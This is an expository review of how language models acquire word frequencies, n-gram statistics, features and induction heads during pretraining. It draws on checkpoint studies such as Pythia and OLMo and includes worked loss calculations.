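# The order in which language models acquire statistics and skills during pretraining

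## Background: pretraining, checkpoints and the question of order

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a large language model. A neural network starts with random weights, receives a very large body of text, and at every position predicts what comes next. After each batch of text, a program called an optimiser adjusts the weights so that the network would have predicted that batch slightly better. Models learn grammar, facts and arithmetic from this one task, but not all at once. Their predictions reflect how often each word occurs before they reflect which words tend to follow which, and models can copy a word from earlier in the text long before they can do multi-step arithmetic. Researchers study what the order is, whether it stays the same from one model to another, and what produces it.

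### Next-token prediction and its loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The Pythia models, which supply much of the evidence on learning order, have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training score, cross-entropy loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

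If the text "The keys to the cabinet" is followed by the token "are", a model that gives "are" a probability of 0.20 has a loss of −ln 0.20, or 1.61 nats. If further training raises the probability to 0.60, the loss falls to 0.51 nats. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 nats. The drop in loss depends only on the ratio between the new and old probabilities, so raising a probability from 0.0001 to 0.0003 lowers the loss by the same 1.10 nats as raising it from 0.20 to 0.60.

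A training step is one update of the model's weights. Each Pythia step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and the full run of 143,000 steps uses about 300 billion. Other developers use different batch sizes, so the same step number can mean a different amount of training data. A table in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) lists OLMo-2-7B at 80 billion tokens by step 19,000, while Pythia had trained on about 40 billion by that step. Comparisons between model families therefore usually use the number of tokens processed.

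### Why the total loss hides the order

The loss that developers watch during a run is an average over all tokens. Suppose each prediction depended on a single skill. The average would then be

L(t) = Σ pₖ ℓₖ(t),

where pₖ is the share of predictions that need skill k and ℓₖ(t) is the loss on those predictions at time t. A skill that matters for one token in a thousand, and that cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 nats to 0.5, lowers the average by 0.0025 nats. Nobody would see that on a plot, even if the model picked up the skill within a few hundred steps.

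Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a toy problem that behaves this way. They trained small networks on 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits of the input was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, and the combined loss fell in a smooth curve. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured the effect on 64 similar tasks and found that the fall in the combined loss was 22.6 times as wide as the median fall on a single task.

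Results on real text are messier. Michaud and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size. The loss on some tokens dropped abruptly once, but most tokens improved at several sizes, as if each prediction drew on several skills. This comparison was across model sizes, not training time, but there is also evidence of hidden transitions within real training runs. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped text samples whose losses changed in similar ways during training. They found clusters with their own interpretable breakthroughs, both in synthetic arithmetic and in English. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports similar evidence from a version of BERT, a model that fills in masked words, trained with a syntactic pattern of attention suppressed. The validation loss declined smoothly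 while the model improved at one context length after another.

To see an order at all, then, researchers have to test patterns and skills separately, on copies of the model saved along the way. Such a copy, saved at a known point in training, is a checkpoint. The acquisition time of a skill is the step or token count at which the model first meets a stated acquisition criterion, for instance 80% accuracy on a test of that skill. (The choice of criterion can change the order that comes out.)

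### The public checkpoint suites

Few developers publish checkpoints. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the existing model families and listed at least eight checkpoints for each BLOOM model and at least two for each OPT model. The Pythia suite, from the research group EleutherAI, has 154 for every model: the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step. The doubling intervals matter because a great deal happens early in training, and step 512 is less than 0.4% of the way through the run. Biderman and colleagues also trained every size on the same text in the same order, and anyone can reconstruct which tokens a checkpoint had already seen. They trained a second copy of the suite on a version of the data without near-duplicate documents.

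| Suite | Model sizes (parameters) | Training tokens | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | eight sizes, 70M to 12B | about 300B | 154 per model, dense before step 1,000 |
| PolyPythias | five sizes, 14M to 410M, nine extra seeds each | about 300B per run | 154 per run |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | 4.05T, 5.6T, 6.6T | thousands across the family |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | up to 5.9T, plus two shorter stages | all that the developers saved |
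| LLM360 Amber | 7B | 1.3T | 360 |
| LLM360 CrystalCoder | 7B | 1.4T | 143 |

The shared data order makes it easier to isolate the effect of size when comparing Pythia models, but if the models acquire skills in the same sequence, that data order might be the cause. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for small models by repeating the Pythia recipe with nine new seeds at each of five sizes. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, here the initial weights and the make-up of the batches. The 45 new runs yielded about 7,000 checkpoints and mostly followed the same timetable. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests began to rise around step 1,000, as did the linguistic information that simple classifiers could extract from the models' internal states. Most of this information had levelled off by step 10,000.

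Van der Wal and colleagues also compared the individual answers of differently seeded models using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Kappa peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5, so two runs can improve on the same schedule and still answer many questions differently. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters broke the pattern, and both had sudden spikes in their loss. The suite stops at that size, so whether larger models are equally regular across seeds is an open question.

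The Allen Institute for AI trained its later OLMo models on far more than Pythia's 300 billion tokens. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 6.6 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor family, released with all its intermediate checkpoints. Both families have a late "mid-training" stage with more mathematics and other selected material, so a skill that appears then may be a result of the change in data. The LLM360 project first released two 7-billion-parameter models with their data and training code, described in *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023), and later a 65-billion-parameter model, described in *LLM360 K2* (2025).

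The newer suites have fewer checkpoints from early in training than Pythia does. Amber's checkpoints are about 3.5 billion tokens apart, while Pythia has twelve within its first 2.1 billion tokens. Olmo 3 has none between steps 0 and 1,000, according to a comparison of suites in *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Studies of the earliest stages therefore rely heavily on Pythia, and studies of harder skills on OLMo and LLM360.

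He and colleagues also give a reason for caution about early dates. In Pythia-1B at step 1,000, if the model's own output matrix converts the internal state after "The keys to the cabinet" into word probabilities, the result is the wrong verb, "is". If the experimenters substitute the output matrix from the end of training, the same state leads to "are". The output matrix reorganises between roughly 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. A test of outputs in this period can therefore date the change in that matrix, although the relevant information may already have been in the model for some time.

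Closed frontier models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, have no public checkpoints. Most developers of open-weights models publish only the final weights, which Walsh and colleagues point out are the end product of a long process. Claims about the order of learning in the largest commercial systems are therefore extrapolations from smaller ones.

### Comparing two orders

The usual tool for comparing the order in one model with the order in another is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It ignores acquisition times and keeps only the ranks. For n items without ties,

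ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's ranks in the two lists.

Suppose model A acquires five tasks in this order: copying a word, forming a plural, naming a capital city, translating a word, adding two numbers. Model B acquires them in the same order, except that it forms plurals before it copies and adds before it translates. The tasks then have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in A and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in B. Four tasks differ by one rank, so the squared differences sum to 4 and Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0.

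Five items are too few to prove much, since about 7% of random orderings would match A's at least this well. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 91 tasks. ρ can also be high when A and B learn at very different speeds, because the ranks don't change if B needs ten times as many tokens as A for every task.

### Candidate explanations

One explanation is that simple patterns come first. Testing it requires a measure of a priori complexity, fixed before any network trains on the pattern, so that a pattern isn't called simple merely because a model learned it early. One such measure is description length, the length of the shortest statement of a rule in some fixed notation. Another is the length of context that a prediction needs. Word frequencies need no preceding tokens and word pairs need one, while choosing "are" in the example above depends on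 "keys", four words earlier. A third comes from the theory of formal grammars, which sorts artificial languages by the kind of machine that can recognise them. A machine with a fixed number of states can recognise the "regular" languages, properly nested brackets require a stack, and a language in which every string is some sequence written twice requires a more powerful machine.

These measures can give very different results. The rule "repeat what came before" is short to state, but it may need a long context and is high in the hierarchy of grammars. A full table of word pairs needs only one token of context, but it has 2.5 billion cells for a vocabulary of 50,000. Liu and colleagues complain, fairly, that work on simplicity in neural networks often doesn't define simplicity precisely enough.

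A different explanation is data frequency. Each update averages over many examples, so a pattern that occurs in more of them has more influence on the update. In one version of their model, Michaud and colleagues assume that the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often predictions use it. A skill needed once in 10,000 predictions would then take ten times as many steps to learn as one needed once in 1,000, regardless of how complex either skill is.

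The order may also come from the training objective, next-token prediction. A model that cannot yet use context minimises its expected loss by predicting each token at its overall frequency. For a vocabulary of four tokens with frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, assigning all four equal probability gives an expected loss of 1.39 nats per token, while matching the frequencies gives 1.21. The model can gain from this at every position from the first training step. With a different objective, the early gains might be different.

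Finally, some skills may have prerequisites, and a model that lacks these learns the skills later or not at all. Minniti and colleagues give the example of computing x⁸, which is hard to learn directly but much easier for a network that can already square a number. They combine this idea with frequency by defining a skill's priority as the share of examples that need it, divided by how hard it is to learn given what the model has already learned. With made-up numbers, a skill needed in 1% of examples with a difficulty of 50 has a priority of 0.0002. A skill needed in 0.2% of examples with a difficulty of 5 has a priority of 0.0004, so the model learns it first even though it is rarer.

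These accounts mostly make the same predictions for natural text. A three-word sequence can never be more common than the two-word sequence it contains, so lengthening a context can only lower its count or leave it unchanged. Component skills also tend to be used more widely than composite ones. Far more text requires identifying a noun phrase than debugging a loop. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the possibility that the apparent preference for simple patterns is really a preference for frequent ones, which happen to be simple because of nature or the way people collect data. Observing more models as they learn from ordinary web text will not settle whether this is the case.

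Artificial tasks can separate the effect of frequency from that of complexity, at least for small networks, because the experimenter sets the frequencies. In the 64-task experiment, Minniti and colleagues kept complexity equal and varied only frequency, and the networks learned more frequent tasks earlier (ρ = −0.80 between frequency and acquisition time). In a second experiment, they paired simple functions with composite functions built from them. When the composites appeared 1.1 times as often as their components, the networks learned the components first. When the composites appeared five times as often, the networks learned most of them before their components, apparently by a direct route that bypassed the components.

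## From word frequencies to word pairs to longer contexts

### Why frequencies come first

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. Suppose that each token v also has an output bias bᵥ, a learned number that the model adds to the token's score at every position, whatever the text. For a single prediction, the derivative of the loss with respect to bᵥ is pᵥ − 1 if v came next and pᵥ if another token did. The average over a batch is therefore

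∂L/∂bᵥ = p̄ᵥ − fᵥ,

where p̄ᵥ is the average probability that the model gave to v and fᵥ is the share of positions at which v came next. The optimiser moves each bias against its gradient. The bias of a token that the model underpredicts goes up, the bias of a token that it overpredicts goes down, and both settle once the average prediction equals the observed frequency. The preceding text appears nowhere in this calculation, so a model can fit the frequencies while the rest of its weights are still close to random.

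In a simple language with two tokens, a and b, the next token after an a is b with probability 0.2, and the next token after a b is a with probability 0.6. Over a long text, switches from a to b must be as common as switches back, so 0.2 × f(a) = 0.6 × f(b), which gives frequencies of 0.75 for a and 0.25 for b. An untrained model that gives each token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 nats. The gradient on the bias of a is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and the gradient on the bias of b is +0.25. With a step size of 1, the first update raises the probability of a to 0.62 and the second raises it to 0.68. When the probability reaches 0.75, the loss is 0.562 nats, and changing the biases cannot lower it further. A model that also uses the previous token to predict the next one can reach 0.544 nats. In this language, learning the frequencies lowers the loss by 0.131 nats, and learning the pairs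 lowers it by only another 0.019.

The same example shows why the model learns word pairs after word frequencies. Let w(c→v) be a weight that adds to the score of v only when the current token is c. Its gradient is the frequency of c multiplied by the model's probability of v after c minus the true probability. At the start, the gradients for predicting a are 0.75 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.225 after an a and 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.025 after a b. They have the same sign and sum to −0.25, the gradient on the bias. Once the model has fitted the frequencies, they become 0.75 × (0.75 − 0.8) = −0.0375 and 0.25 × (0.75 − 0.6) = +0.0375, which sum to zero. From then on, only weights that distinguish a from b can lower the loss.

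With two tokens, the pair weights still get large gradients from the first step. With 50,000 tokens, every position in a batch contributes to the gradients on the biases, but a token that makes up one position in 10,000 contributes to its own pair weights only at those positions. (Adam and similar optimisers rescale the gradient of each weight, which narrows the gap in speed, though the rare token still supplies few examples.)

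A Transformer, the standard design for language models, has no separate weight for each pair of tokens. It converts the current token into a vector, passes the vector through a stack of layers, and compares the result with the rows of an output matrix, one for each possible next token. For the model to predict token b after token a, training has to align the vector computed from a with the row for b, and both are random at first. Sequences of three or more tokens also require attention, the part of each layer that moves information between positions, because without it the vector at the current position contains nothing about earlier tokens.

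Pythia has no separate output bias, but its output matrix can do the same job. As He and colleagues describe it, each prediction pulls the row of the correct next token towards the current internal state and pushes every other row away. If the internal states at different positions share a component, the pulls and pushes along it add up over the whole batch, much as they would for a bias. The matrix's learning rate has a large effect early in training. He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in this rate. After 0.27 billion tokens, the model with four times the usual rate had a loss 1.20 nats below the baseline and 2.08 nats below the model with a quarter of the usual rate. After 10 billion tokens, all the losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. The researchers ran each condition once.

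### Text that contains only n-gram statistics

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence for a more general hypothesis, the distributional simplicity bias. Under this hypothesis, networks first use the low-order statistics of their inputs, such as averages, and only later use correlations among larger numbers of input elements.

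To test language models, Belrose and colleagues counted single tokens and token pairs in the Pile, Pythia's training text, and generated artificial text from the counts. In the unigram version, they drew every token independently at its overall frequency. In the bigram version, each token depended only on the one before it, so only neighbouring tokens fitted together. They made three- and four-token versions from a subset of the Pile. They then measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on sequences of 2,049 tokens.

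The loss on the unigram and bigram text fell steeply, reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, and then rose until about step 1,024. It reached its low point earlier on unigram text than on bigram text. Changing the seed had very little effect, and extending the warm-up period (the early steps in which the learning rate rises) to 14,300 steps in two small models did not consistently change the shape of the loss curves.

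The two-token language has the same fall and rise. Shuffling its text leaves only the token frequencies, 0.75 for a and 0.25 for b. On the shuffled text, an untrained model has a loss of 0.693 nats, and a model that has learned only the frequencies has a loss of 0.562. A model that has learned the true pairs predicts b after a with a probability of 20%, but b follows a 25% of the time in the shuffled text, and the loss rises to 0.580. A rising loss on unigram text therefore means that the model has begun to use something that the unigram text lacks.

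Pythia's loss on the artificial text fell again after step 1,024, probably because the models had learned to infer the statistics from the sequence itself. The loss on the three- and four-token versions never rose, though on the three-token version it levelled off around the time the loss on the shorter versions was rising. The experiment therefore supports a sequence of stages for single tokens and pairs, but the evidence for anything longer is much less clear.

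Belrose and colleagues also tried to explain why image classifiers and language models should behave alike. The low-order statistics of an image are moments of its pixel values. The first moments are averages, the second moments are averages of products of two pixels, and so on. Text can be put in a similar form by writing each token as a list of zeros with a single one. With a vocabulary of "apple" and "pear", the sequence "apple apple pear" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1). Over many sequences, the average of the second number is the probability that the first token is "pear", and the average of the second number times the fifth is the probability that the first token is "pear" and the third is "apple". Every moment of these lists is the probability of some combination of tokens at particular positions. A model's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens, are a linear transformation of the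 lists, so two bodies of text with the same n-gram statistics up to length k have embeddings with the same moments up to order k.

This theorem is about data and doesn't establish which moments a network will learn first. Belrose and colleagues address that question informally by expanding the expected loss around the average input, so that each term multiplies a moment by a derivative of the loss. In an untrained network, the terms shrink rapidly as their order increases. Belrose and colleagues suggest that it therefore seems natural for the terms to become important in roughly increasing order during training.

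Their experiments with images are stronger evidence than this argument because they involve direct intervention. The researchers edited pictures from one category, such as aeroplanes, so that the averages and covariances of the pixels matched those of another category. After 1,024 steps, one type of network put over 40% of the edited pictures in the category whose statistics they had been given, compared with 10% expected by chance. Later in training, the networks became much less sensitive to such edits.

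### The same progression in three architectures

Belrose and colleagues used only Pythia in their language experiments, so the progression could have been specific to Transformers or to the Pile. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested both possibilities on 1,418 checkpoints in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They included two designs without standard attention, Mamba and RWKV, which carry a running summary of the text from one token to the next.

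| Models | Architecture | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and PolyPythias | Transformer | 14M to 12B | the Pile |
| Open-GPT2 | Transformer | 117M and 345M | OpenWebText |
| Parc-Pythia | Transformer | 160M | OpenWebText |
| Parc-Mamba | state-space model | 130M | OpenWebText |
| Parc-RWKV | recurrent network | 169M | OpenWebText |

Michaelov and colleagues trained the three Parc groups themselves, with six seeds each. The groups shared a tokenizer and, for a given seed, received the same sequences at the same steps, so they differed mainly in architecture. The runs were short, at 4,000 steps or about 2 billion tokens.

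Michaelov and colleagues tested checkpoints on about 78,000 words in ordinary English sentences from the web. None of the sentences were in any model's training text. For each word, they compared the log-probability that a checkpoint gave it with five n-gram estimates, for n from 1 to 5, computed from counts in the model's own training corpus. Where the corpus did not contain a long sequence, they used the count of a shorter one.

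In every group of models, the correlation with single-word frequency peaked first, then the correlation with word pairs, and so on towards n = 5. As the correlations with longer sequences rose, those with shorter ones fell, and they fell further in larger models. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two Parc models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when only one of them was a Transformer.

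The n-gram estimates also correlate with each other, because a word that is common overall tends to be common after any given phrase. In a second experiment, Michaelov and colleagues separated the influences with a linear regression:

log P(w) = β₀ + β₁ log P₁(w) + β₅ log P₅(w) + βₛ s(w).

Here P(w) is the model's probability for the word, P₁ is the word's frequency, and P₅ is its probability given the four preceding words. The last predictor, s(w), is the similarity in meaning between the word and its context, computed from separately trained word vectors. All the variables are on a common scale so that their coefficients can be compared.

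The coefficients went through three phases. In the first, β₁ rose sharply from around zero, βₛ rose with it, and β₅ dipped slightly below zero. In the second, β₁ fell while β₅ climbed steeply. In the third, the coefficients changed more slowly and began to stabilise. The weight on similarity in meaning (βₛ) appeared early and persisted, even with both n-gram estimates in the regression.

At the peak of β₁, the three predictors explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in log-probability, depending on the model. The 98% is not very surprising, since a model that predicted from frequencies alone would give 100%. The share of variance explained then dropped as β₁ dropped, but it stayed above half for every model tested. The fit was almost as good on words that the regression had not used, and it hardly changed when Michaelov and colleagues took their n-gram counts from the other corpus.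 The fit declined furthest in the largest Pythia models, which were also pulling ahead on standard benchmarks at that point, so the three predictors did not capture most of what those models were learning by then.

Even late in training, β₁ remained positive, meaning the models gave common words more probability than the five-word estimates would justify. Michaelov and colleagues interpret this as a lasting bias towards frequent words. Some of the excess could instead come from the estimates, which are unreliable for sequences that occur only a few times in the corpus.

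In the regressions, smaller models stay closer to word frequencies, which seems to conflict with a suggestion by Belrose and colleagues. On their artificial bigram text, the loss of smaller models gradually rose again late in training, and they speculated that larger models retain early n-gram knowledge better. But the two studies measure different things. A large model could recognise random text and predict it well, yet make little use of raw frequencies in an ordinary sentence.

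Michaelov and colleagues could not explain the timing of the phases. Larger Pythia models generally went through them earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two Open-GPT2 models went through them later. The amount of text doesn't explain the timing either, because the models trained on OpenWebText generally entered each phase in fewer steps than Pythia, even though each of their steps used only a quarter as many tokens. The evidence from other architectures is also limited to models of 130 to 169 million parameters early in training. All of these results are correlations between outputs and counts, so we can't tell from them whether a model whose probabilities resemble those of a bigram table contains anything like one.

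### Where a Transformer keeps its word pairs

Chang and Bergen reported in 2022 that language models match single-word frequencies first and then the frequencies of word pairs, or bigrams. In *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), they looked for these pair statistics inside models. They froze a model's weights and trained a mask to set as many of them as possible to zero while requiring the remaining network to reproduce the bigram probabilities. The mask did not apply to the token embeddings, output matrix or normalisation weights.

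In Pythia and GPT-2 models of up to about a billion parameters, roughly 10 million weights were enough to approximate a bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current token alone. This number was about the same regardless of model size. In Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings gave token-by-token losses that correlated at 0.959 with those of a true bigram model. The correlation for the full model was only 0.632, because by the end of training it predicts from much more than the current token.

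The largest share of these weights was in the feed-forward part of the first layer, which processes each position separately. This fits the argument about paths, since a bigram prediction depends only on the current token. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, the attention weights that determine which positions the model attends to made up 6.3% of the subnetwork. Chang and Bergen also found that the first layer turns internal states sharply away from the representation of the current token and towards that of the next one. In GPT-2 large, the typical angle between the internal state and the final output representation fell from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees in that layer.

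The mask is also trained, and a large random network contains many possible subnetworks. Even in untrained models, Chang and Bergen could find subnetworks whose predictions somewhat resembled bigram predictions, and these too were concentrated in the first layer. Location alone is therefore weak evidence of what pretraining has done. Removing the weights is a better test. When Chang and Bergen deleted the bigram subnetwork from a trained model, the model repeated a single frequent token, and its loss rose about as much as when they deleted a slightly larger set of weights chosen for their importance to the model's own predictions. Deleting a random set of weights with the same size and distribution had almost no effect.

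In Pythia-1B, the subnetwork matched bigrams best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions most resembled them. The stages therefore overlapped, since the model was still improving its knowledge of word pairs after its predictions had begun to move away from bigrams. After step 4,000, the same information took more weights to extract. A subnetwork of 500,000 weights had a correlation with bigrams of 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at the end of pretraining. Chang and Bergen suggest that some of the weights had taken on additional, more subtle predictions. Bigram knowledge still remained a component of the later model.

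### Features that form after the first thousand steps

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked the internal states of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B across 32 checkpoints. They used a crosscoder, a tool that breaks internal states down into many features, each active on only a small part of the text. For example, a feature might respond to plural nouns. A single crosscoder covers all the checkpoints, so researchers can compare the same feature's strength across them.

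Most features began to form around step 1,000, after the loss had already fallen a long way. Ge and colleagues found that before then, the models' predictions quickly came close to the true distributions of single tokens and token pairs. A model that uses long contexts could also match these distributions, but the training loss in this period was close to the lowest value that a model could reach with those statistics alone. Ge and colleagues conclude that pretraining has a statistical phase followed by a feature-learning phase.

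In Pythia-6.9B, features that depend on the immediately preceding token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features for repeating earlier sequences and features sensitive to the wider context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A similar progression occurred within a single task in Pythia-160M. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", the model must identify "teachers" as plural and "near the desk" as an interruption. Features for plural nouns formed before features that detect the interrupting phrase.

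Ge and colleagues also asked another language model to rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variance. The ratings were based on the text that activated each trained feature, so they don't measure complexity independently of the trained model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a related shift in another set of Pythia checkpoints, from features that detect a particular token, such as the ending "-ans", to features for whole groups, such as nouns derived from verbs. The shift continued after accuracy levelled off.

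The boundary between the two phases is probably less sharp inside the model than in its outputs. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, He and colleagues could already use a simple classifier to tell whether the subject of a phrase like "The keys to the cabinet" was singular or plural. The classifier used only the internal state at the last word, so the model must have carried information forward from "keys", even though its choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance.

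### Whether the prediction task forces this path

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction may be the main cause of these phases. They write that models perhaps "cannot help but first crawl through n-gram predictions". Their best evidence is that Transformers, Mamba and RWKV go through the phases in the same order, which makes it hard to attribute the order to attention.

The first stage depends on the data as well as the task. Suppose that in the two-token language each token followed the other nine times out of ten. Both would have a frequency of 0.5, so an untrained model's biases would already be correct, and its loss of 0.693 nats would be the lowest possible using frequencies alone. Learning pairs would lower the loss to 0.325 nats. A model trained on this text would therefore have no unigram stage. Models trained on natural language have one because a few words are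 extremely common and most are rare, as is true of both corpora that Michaelov and colleagues used.

This order of learning may not depend on next-token prediction either. The image classifiers that Belrose and colleagues studied had a different objective, but they also responded to averages and covariances before more complicated statistics. This suggests that the order comes from something more general about how gradient descent trains neural networks, at least on data whose low-order statistics are useful.

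The case for a forced order is also weaker for longer sequences than for single words. A model needs only a bias or its equivalent to fit word frequencies, and every position in the text contributes to the fit. There is no comparable reason for a model to finish learning pairs before it starts on triples. The peaks that Michaelov and colleagues found come from correlations over tens of thousands of words, so they are compatible with a model learning a common three-word phrase well before a rare pair.

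## How and when induction heads form

An induction head is an attention head in a Transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that came after it. In *Harry Potter*, for example, the word after "Mrs" is often "Dursley". Corpus-wide counts help little in predicting this name because it rarely occurs outside the book, but a model can find an earlier "Mrs" in the same text and copy the next word. This is a simple form of in-context learning, which means using information in the current text to predict better without changing the weights.

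### How the circuit copies a name

Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head computes a query, compares it with a key from each position so far, and attends most to the positions where the two match best. It then adds information from those positions to the current position's vector.

Take the text "Mrs Dursley smiled as Mrs", and treat each word as one token. The circuit needs heads in two different layers:

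1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head looks back one position and copies the token it finds there. At "Dursley", it leaves a mark that means "the token before this one was Mrs".
2. In a later layer, at the final "Mrs", the induction head searches for that mark. It finds the mark at "Dursley", attends to that position and raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

The circuit works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the match scores. If the match scores 5 and the other four positions score 0, "Dursley" gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or 97%, of the induction head's attention. With one match in a text of 1,000 tokens, the same score gets only 13%, so a match in a longer text needs a higher score to get the same share of attention.

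Without the mark, the induction head can't find the token that followed "Mrs". It could find the earlier "Mrs" itself, but copying from there would predict "Mrs" again. The previous-token head is useful by itself, because two preceding tokens predict the next one better than one does. This suggests the previous-token head should form first, but experiments on small models have found a more complicated order.

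### A sudden improvement early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked 34 Transformers with up to 13 billion parameters during training. They measured in-context learning as

score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50,

averaged over many texts. The score becomes more negative as a model makes better use of the extra 450 tokens. In models with at least two layers, its size rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats in a narrow window early in training, and then stayed there. One-layer models improved very little.

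Induction heads formed in the same window. To identify them, Olsson and colleagues gave the models a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, they checked whether each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time, and whether it raised that token's score. The training loss also fell faster than usual during the window, which left a bump in the curve. One model's predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* changed in ways consistent with copying. It became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that recurs, and worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses.

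Olsson and colleagues report that induction heads form between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, although they give 1 to 3 billion for their small models. In Pythia, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens corresponds to about steps 1,200 to 2,400. This is soon after step 1,024, when Pythia's loss on artificial n-gram text begins to fall again, probably because of in-context learning. The models and training data differ, so the agreement could be a coincidence. The small models' learning rate was also rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which may have affected the exact timing.

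Two experiments provide stronger evidence than timing alone. In one, Olsson and colleagues changed how each head computes its keys, so that the key at position j became

σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁,

where α is a learned number and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. The key at "Dursley" can then include "Mrs" directly, and the circuit no longer needs a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models also showed the sudden improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. In the other experiment, the researchers removed heads from trained models one at a time. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads.

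The case is much weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues didn't remove heads from their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 checkpoints for each, so changes that appeared simultaneous might have happened at different times. They also point out that models might learn a general ability to combine heads across layers during this window. Induction heads would then be one of several circuits that form together, and the others could account for part of the improvement.

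The mechanism may keep changing after the window even if the score stays constant. As training continues, a model predicts token 50 better, so a further gain of 0.4 nats by token 500 becomes harder to achieve. A two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model ended up with about the same score, but the larger model predicted better at every position and gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens.

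Some induction heads do more than copy. In the largest model, Olsson and colleagues found one that also matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another attended to earlier lines that followed the same pattern, such as a month and then an animal, even when the words differed. These examples make a wider role plausible, but they are too few to show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

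### Learning to count within a sequence

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied the transition in a task with a known best solution. They trained small Transformers on Markov chains, which are random sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it. Every sequence came from a new chain, usually with two or three possible tokens, so a model could not memorise which token tends to follow which. It had to count pairs within the current sequence. The best estimate of the probability that token j comes after token i is

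(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k),

where cᵢⱼ is the number of times j has followed i so far, Nᵢ is the number of times any token has followed i, and k is the number of possible tokens.

Suppose the sequence so far is a b a a b a b b a. The token b has followed a three times out of four, so the best estimate of the probability that b comes next is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67. A model that counts only single tokens would estimate about 0.44, because four of the nine tokens are b, and a model that ignores the context would estimate 0.5.

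Two-layer Transformers started with uniform predictions, then counted single tokens, then counted pairs. Their loss dropped quickly to the level of single-token counting, stayed near it for a long time, and dropped quickly again when an induction head formed. This head attends to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so it can estimate a probability instead of copying one answer. Runs with ten different seeds went through the same stages at somewhat different times. One-layer models never learned to count pairs. When each token depended on the previous two, models with three heads per layer later learned to count triples as well.

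To test whether learning to count single tokens helps or hinders learning to count pairs, Edelman and colleagues changed the chains so that both tokens were about equally common in every sequence, which made single-token counts useless. Models trained on these sequences learned to count pairs much faster and without a long plateau, even when measured by their loss on the original kind of sequence. The simpler solution therefore seems to delay the better one, though Edelman and colleagues write only that it "may" do so.

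But the change also made the current token a stronger signal of what comes next, which could account for some of the increase in speed. In the original two-token task, the probability that b comes next differs by 1/3 on average depending on whether the current token is a or b. In the altered task, the average difference is about 1/2.

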